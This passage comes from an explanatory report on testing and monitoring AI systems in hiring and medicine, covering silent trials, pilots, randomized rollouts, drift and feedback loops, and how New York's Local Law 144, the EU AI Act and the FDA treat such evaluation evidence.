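The share of live X-rays flagged is the only figure that comes from the silent trial alone. The hospitals learned from it that the clinicians' choice would put about a fifth of X-rays in the fast queue. For the last row, the researchers assumed that 1% of the live X-rays showed a cancer. If the true share were 0.5%, the clinicians' choice would flag about 45 X-rays for each cancer found, and if it were 2%, about 11.

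The share of past cancers flagged is probably higher than it would be for lung cancers in general. The researchers left out cancers that do not show on an X-ray, which may be up to 20% of the total, and any that the original radiologist missed. They also chose the findings using the same data they used to measure performance. The cancer patients were about 12 years older on average than the other patients, so some findings may have been more common among them because of age. The researchers did not break down the main results by sex, age or ethnicity, so a hospital could not use them to check fairness.

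A silent trial is easier to evaluate when every outcome is known soon. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that silently predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to a British children's hospital over six months. Staff could check each prediction when the child went home.

### How long a silent trial of a hiring screen would take

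Suppose a company wants to test software that recommends which job applicants to reject. During a silent trial, recruiters assess every application without seeing the recommendations. An error is a recommendation to reject a qualified applicant. The company wants to detect a difference in error rates if the rate is 10% in one group and 15% in another.

It chooses a significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. It also chooses 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the rates really are 10% and 15%. The number of qualified applicants it needs in each group is about

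n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

If the smaller group supplies 8 qualified applicants a day, the trial takes about 85 days. If one applicant in five is qualified, the recruiters must assess about 3,400 applications from that group.

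Including four times as many cases from the larger group helps somewhat, reducing the number needed from the smaller group to about 470, which takes 59 days to collect. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. For error rates of 10% and 12%, the company would need about 3,800 cases per group, or 16 months at the same pace.

Finding no significant difference would not prove that the two groups' error rates are equal. With 680 cases per group and an observed rate of 10% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about ±3 percentage points. The company should therefore decide in advance how large a gap it would accept and check whether the whole interval lies below that limit.

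The calculation also treats the recruiters' judgments as correct. If the recruiters undervalue one group's qualifications, the trial will count some of the software's mistakes as correct rejections. Later job performance would be a better measure, but it takes months to observe and exists only for people the company hires.

### Pilots with human review

A silent trial cannot measure effects on decisions, because people who never see the outputs make the same decisions as they would without the system. Suppose the hiring software would wrongly recommend rejecting 15% of qualified women. If recruiters reversed two-thirds of these recommendations, 5% of qualified women would be wrongly rejected, and if they reversed none, 15% would. The silent trial would give the same result in both cases. For the same reason, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent use cannot directly show whether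 AI reduces pathologists' workload or the time they need to report a result.

In a pilot, some staff see the outputs and use them under close supervision. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends recording whether clinicians understand the outputs, why they override them, and whether alerts reach the right person. It also recommends testing what happens when the system fails.

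Human review protects people only if reviewers disagree with the system when it is wrong. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) mentions a probable case of automation bias, in which people accept a system's output too readily. A recruiter who sees "reject" beside a name may look for reasons to agree. A company can check for this by having a second recruiter assess a random sample of the same applications without seeing the recommendations.

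Pilots can also make a system look better than it is. Managers may choose enthusiastic staff, who may check outputs more carefully than busy colleagues will a year later. A small pilot may also include few people from minority groups, so chance could explain some of the gaps it finds between groups, as in Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check.

### Randomized and stepped rollouts

Comparing results before and after launch is the easiest way to judge whether a system improves outcomes, but other things may have changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues report that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 67% in New Jersey after the state began using risk scores widely in release decisions. They also warn that the effects of such scores are difficult to separate from those of wider criminal justice reforms.

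Random assignment removes this problem. Individual people can be the unit, but a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* therefore describes trials that assign whole wards or hospitals, known as cluster randomized trials. These need more people, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar results. With m patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between patients in the same ward, the required number grows by a factor of

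1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

In a stepped rollout, every site eventually gets the system, in random order. Each month, researchers compare the sites that already have it with those still waiting, so a change that affects all of them at once does not distort the result. This design suits an organization that intends to adopt the system but cannot install it everywhere at once. If the first sites do badly, the organization can cancel the rollout to the others.

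Such trials can show large benefits. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which using data to advise students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, an observational study of a system that predicts which pupils will drop out found little or no effect.

Randomized evaluations of medical AI are still uncommon. In the 2026 review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, 5.8% of the records in the main analysis involved a randomized evaluation, and 5.5% involved validation at outside or multiple centers.

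### Monitoring for drift

Drift is gradual or sudden distribution shift after release. Staff can check inputs and outputs immediately, but outcomes may not be known for months. Suppose the hiring software normally rejects 20% of applicants and the company receives 500 applications a week. The weekly rejection rate will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the company investigates whenever the rate is more than three standard deviations from normal, roughly below 15% or above 25%, it will have a false alarm about once every seven years.

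For a group that sends 50 applications a week, the same rule allows any rate between about 3% and 37%. A serious change affecting only this group could go unnoticed for a long time unless the company also combines the group's results over several weeks.

Drift can also leave the AUROC almost unchanged. If an illness becomes half as common at every risk score, a score of 20% will correspond to a risk of about 10%. The model still ranks patients in nearly the same order, so the AUROC barely changes, but doctors who rely on the scores will treat too many people. El Arab and colleagues describe one study in which calibration worsened while the AUROC stayed relatively stable, and another in which patient data changed in clinically important ways without an obvious fall in overall performance.

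Some changes come from the organization itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that, with language models, suppliers release new versions, staff rewrite prompts, and the documents the model draws on change. Each change is a reason to repeat the relevant offline tests and, for high-risk uses, perhaps to run a short silent trial. New installations also take time to settle, so *Validation is not enough* analyzes the first six months after launch separately.

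There is little published evidence on monitoring. El Arab and colleagues searched for studies of clinical AI after development, and only 18 of the 1,214 records they found met their criteria. Most of the 18 studies came from high-income countries, radiology was overrepresented, and none was a prospective trial of an intervention. The review used narrow criteria and covered only peer-reviewed journals. It describes only two models that researchers ran silently, compared with 75 silent evaluations in the other review. Hospitals and vendors may therefore do more monitoring than these 18 studies cover, but there is little evidence about which methods prevent harm.

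### When warnings change the outcomes

As with the Epic sepsis alerts, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if doctors act on it in time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure, which fluids and drugs can prevent.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 75 of these 100. In a silent trial, half of its flags are correct and it catches 75% of cases. After launch, doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 50 of the 75 cases.

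| | Silent trial | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop low blood pressure | 75 of 150 | 25 of 150 |
| Unflagged patients who develop it | 25 of 850 | 25 of 850 |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 17% |
| Apparent share of cases caught | 75% | 50% |

The model predicts as well as before and its use has halved the number of cases, yet both measures have fallen. A hospital that relied on these measures might withdraw a useful model. If it retrained the model on the new records, the new version might learn that patients like those the old one flagged are at low risk, and stop flagging them.

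The results for unflagged patients stay the same because doctors treat these patients as before. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use this to correct the other measures. In the example, the corrected precision is

(flagged patients with low blood pressure + cases prevented) / all flagged patients = (25 + 50) / 150 = 50%.

Nobody can count prevented cases directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more people receive it after launch. In their simulations, when the model raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected precision was off by about 65% of its true value, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. With real patients, the method depends on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to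 get because doctors often give a treatment to the sickest people. It also works only for yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient.

Another option is to withhold the outputs for a few randomly chosen patients and measure the system's accuracy among them. This gives a clean comparison, but withholding outputs becomes harder to justify once staff rely on the system and there is good evidence that it helps.

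A harmful model can look better after launch. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it begins treating only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

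Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. Among those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Among those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. If the new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because more of its pessimistic predictions come true. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would see an improvement. To detect the harm, it would need to compare survival with that of similar patients under the old policy.

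### What to decide before testing

Organizations should set the rules for launching a system before they see any results. Otherwise, people who want to launch it can choose whichever metric or limit makes it look acceptable. The table gives an example for the hiring software.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommending rejections for office jobs at one company, with a recruiter making each final decision |
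| Groups | Sex, age band, ethnicity and disability, plus any combination with enough cases |
| Harm thresholds | The software rejects at most 15% of qualified applicants in any group, and the gap between groups is below 5 percentage points |
| Comparison with current practice | Recruiters' own error rates on the same applications, as judged by a separate panel |
| Stopping rule for the pilot | The company pauses the pilot if recruiters overturn at least 5 of the first 50 recommended rejections |
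| Appeals | Any rejected applicant can get a new review within ten days from someone who has not seen the recommendation |
| Off switch | The head of recruitment or a named deputy can stop the software at once, without asking the vendor |

To compare the software with current practice, the company has to measure its present process, which it may never have done. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organization would do without a predictive model, such as following fixed priority rules. A company might find that a simple checklist makes fewer mistakes than either its recruiters or the software.

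A stopping rule should pause a pilot for serious problems but not for every run of bad luck. The rule in the table would pause the pilot by mistake about 2% of the time if recruiters would overturn 3% of recommendations in the long run, and would pause it about 89% of the time if they would overturn 15%. Repeated checks need stricter limits. Testing for a difference five times as data accumulate, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of finding one that does not exist. The simplest correction is to use a 1% level for each of the five checks. A single severe event, such as the software rejecting everyone who mentions a disability, should stop the pilot without any statistical test.

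Being able to switch the system off is useful only if the company can work without it. Recruiters who have not read a full set of applications for two years may struggle to start again, so the company should practice returning to the old process.

### Cost and delay

This testing takes time, and people who would have benefited have to wait. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined groups that had introduced models to predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. On average, their silent evaluations lasted 4.4 months and their small clinical trials 10.1 months. Every group that reported fewer deaths had run such a trial, but this is weak evidence that testing saves lives, since groups that run trials are more likely to measure deaths.

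Whether a silent trial is worth the delay depends largely on how likely the system is to be faulty. Suppose a working system would prevent two serious injuries a month and a faulty one would cause three. A four-month silent trial would reliably show which kind it is, and without the trial nobody would notice a fault for two years.

| Chance that the system is faulty | Net injuries prevented in two years, immediate release | Net injuries prevented in two years, silent trial first |
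|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 28 |
| 5% | 42 | 38 |

The trial more than doubles the expected benefit if the chance of a fault is 30%, but at 5% the delay allows more injuries than the trial prevents. Good monitoring would strengthen the case for immediate release, because staff would discover a fault sooner. But monitoring reveals faults slowly when outcomes take months to appear, and it cannot undo an injury. The totals also don't show who is injured. A system could prevent more injuries than it causes and still harm one group unacceptably.

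How much testing a system needs can depend on how severe the possible harm is, how easily people can reverse it, and how much evidence exists. For software that suggests wording for internal emails, a short local test, a gradual release and an easy way to report problems may be enough. Hiring software can wrongly deny someone a job, and the applicant may never learn of the mistake, so it also warrants a silent trial and a pilot. A system that influences medical treatment usually also needs a controlled comparison of outcomes, unless earlier trials in similar places have provided one.

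Organizations can also share the work. The Manchester team offers other hospitals its spreadsheet for choosing urgent findings, and several small employers could pool their results to get enough cases from minority groups. Each organization would still need a short silent trial, since a problem like the wrong file format can occur at only one site.

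## Offline tests as a legal condition of release

Some laws make testing a condition of selling or using an AI system. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The EU's AI Act requires testing and monitoring of systems it classifies as high-risk, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews performance evidence for medical devices.

| | New York hiring tools | EU high-risk systems | US medical devices |
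|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, enforced since July 2023 | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | In force |
| Evidence needed before use or sale | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Tests against metrics and thresholds that the developer chooses, plus checks on the data | Depends on risk and novelty |
| Can offline results be the only performance evidence? | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, for many devices |
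| Evidence of outcomes required | None | Performance data and reports of serious incidents after release | Usually clinical trials for the riskiest devices; reports of deaths and serious injuries for all |

### The impact ratio in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

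An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool advances 240 of 600 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

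Auditors normally use historical data from employers' past use of the tool. If there isn't enough, they may use test data, but the published summary must explain why and describe how they obtained it, according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*. The rule doesn't specify how closely test data must resemble real applications. This matters because, in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, gaps that were absent with simple prompts appeared with realistic ones.

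Unlike most benchmarks, an audit of historical data describes what happened to real applicants. But it covers only who advanced, not who was qualified or eventually hired.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool unchanged. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Publishing a poor result could therefore help someone sue the employer, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

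### Compliance with the New York law

Employers can also decide that the law does not cover them. Under the city's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So an employer can argue that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. When documents were missing, outsiders could not tell whether the employer had broken the law, used no such tool, or considered its tool exempt.

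The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized DCWP's handling of complaints and its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

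The 32 companies may not be typical, so these figures do not give a citywide violation rate. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller measured whether bias audits changed who got jobs.

DCWP has committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) compared it with new rules in Illinois. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people when they use it. The Illinois rules do not specify how to test for discrimination.

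### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and deciding who can receive welfare benefits. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including those for medical devices, and AI in the products they cover can also be high-risk.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and set a start date of August 2, 2028, for Annex I systems. One stated reason was that technical standards were late.

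A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

### What EU developers will have to test

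Article 10 of the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as the intended purpose requires, reflect the place and setting of use. A skin-condition model trained on US patients, for example, might need testing on European ones.

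Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendments let developers and users of AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. This permission already applies. They may not pass the sensitive data to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These safeguards make it harder for an outsider to repeat the analysis, or for the developer to check later whether the correction still works.

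Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the system's instructions, but Article 15 sets no minimum score (European Commission, *Article 15*). It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

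Testing in real-world conditions is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a developer who runs such a test outside a regulatory sandbox (a test environment that authorities supervise) must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. That would be long enough for the hiring company in the earlier example to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, but not between 10% and 12%. The Act would therefore allow, but not require, a live pilot like Amsterdam's, which revealed gaps that the city's offline tests had missed.

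After release, developers will have to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The data should show whether the system still complies with the Act, but developers do not have to compare outcomes with what would have happened without the system. They must also report serious incidents. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments removed its power to make a template binding.

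A good offline score is not enough to comply with the Act, which also requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. But offline tests can supply all the performance evidence a developer has before release. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the developer assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

### Standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into criteria that developers can test against. A system that meets a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

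The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on October 21, 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two European standards organizations responsible missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems. It can help a company organize its testing, but the standards on how to measure bias, accuracy and robustness were still in development.

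The choice of metric in a standard could decide which systems count as fair, as it did in Amsterdam, so it matters who makes that choice. On November 27, 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the FDA accepts before clearance

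US law requires different evidence for different medical devices. Most AI devices are cleared by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it less safe or effective. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process instead. The riskiest devices need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Some decision-support software is exempt because clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

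FDA guidance describes two main kinds of test for software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. In a standalone test, the software analyzes stored images and the manufacturer compares its marks with the correct answers. In a reader study, clinicians interpret images with and without the software. This can reveal whether they ignore good advice or follow bad advice, but a reader study usually uses stored images too, and nobody's treatment depends on the answers. Clinicians may also behave differently in a study, as radiologists apparently did in the mammography reading test.

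The FDA sometimes receives evidence from new patients. In 2018, it authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, after reviewing a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. The study tested accuracy under realistic conditions but did not follow patients to see whether the software prevented vision loss.

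Offline results can be enough to establish a device's performance for clearance, although the manufacturer must also meet other requirements, such as those on labeling. After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, as well as some malfunctions. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out successful uses and many failures go unnoticed. If both the software and the radiologist miss a tumor, for example, people may not connect the later diagnosis with the software.

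The FDA has considered asking for more. In draft guidance in January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers report performance for different patient groups and describe any plans for monitoring it after release. On September 30, 2025, it requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, which it said built on a November 2024 advisory committee meeting. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, reports that the FDA asked how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, and that comments were due by December 1, 2025. The agency also asked which metrics to use and when human experts should review results, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The request placed no new duties on manufacturers.

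### Should the law use simple metrics?

A simple metric is easy to check. Anyone with the number of applicants and the number selected in each group can recalculate an impact ratio, and an inspector can see whether an employer has published one. Error rates are more informative, but calculating them requires judging who was qualified, and that judgment may be biased. A fixed formula also prevents a vendor from choosing whichever fairness metric makes its product look best.

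However, the results are less comparable than they seem, because the ratio depends on the applicants as well as the tool. The ratio can also be very uncertain for small groups. In the example with 400 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.63 to 0.90. If only 20 women had applied and 6 had advanced, the ratio would be the same but the interval would run from about 0.38 to 1.48.

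A tool can also have a perfect ratio and still treat one group much worse. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 200 in each group are qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants advanced | 150 | 150 |
| Qualified applicants advanced | 140 | 70 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

The impact ratio is 1, but qualified women are more than twice as likely to be rejected as qualified men. A vendor could produce this result by taking a tool that favors men and advancing extra women at random until the selection rates match.

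Combining data can also hide disparities. New York allows an audit to pool historical data from several employers. Suppose two companies have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women at the first company, and the reverse at the second, the ratio is 0.6 for women at the first and for men at the second, but 1 in the pooled data. For tools that score candidates, the ratio depends only on who scores above the median. Equal numbers of men and women could do so even if the ten top-scoring candidates, the only ones the employer interviews, are all men.

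Broad duties like those in the AI Act can cover such cases, since a developer that knows of one would struggle to call its bias checks adequate. But without standards, a developer cannot be sure which checks are enough, and an authority has to argue over what "appropriate" means for each system. By contrast, an inspector can easily check the calculation required by the New York law, but that law gives the inspector no power to act on a bad result.

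A law could combine the two by using a simple metric to decide when an employer must investigate further. For example, it could require employers to have independent reviewers assess a sample of rejected applicants when the ratio is below 0.8. Regulators would also need to review some tools with good ratios, because a tool like the one in the table would never trigger an investigation.
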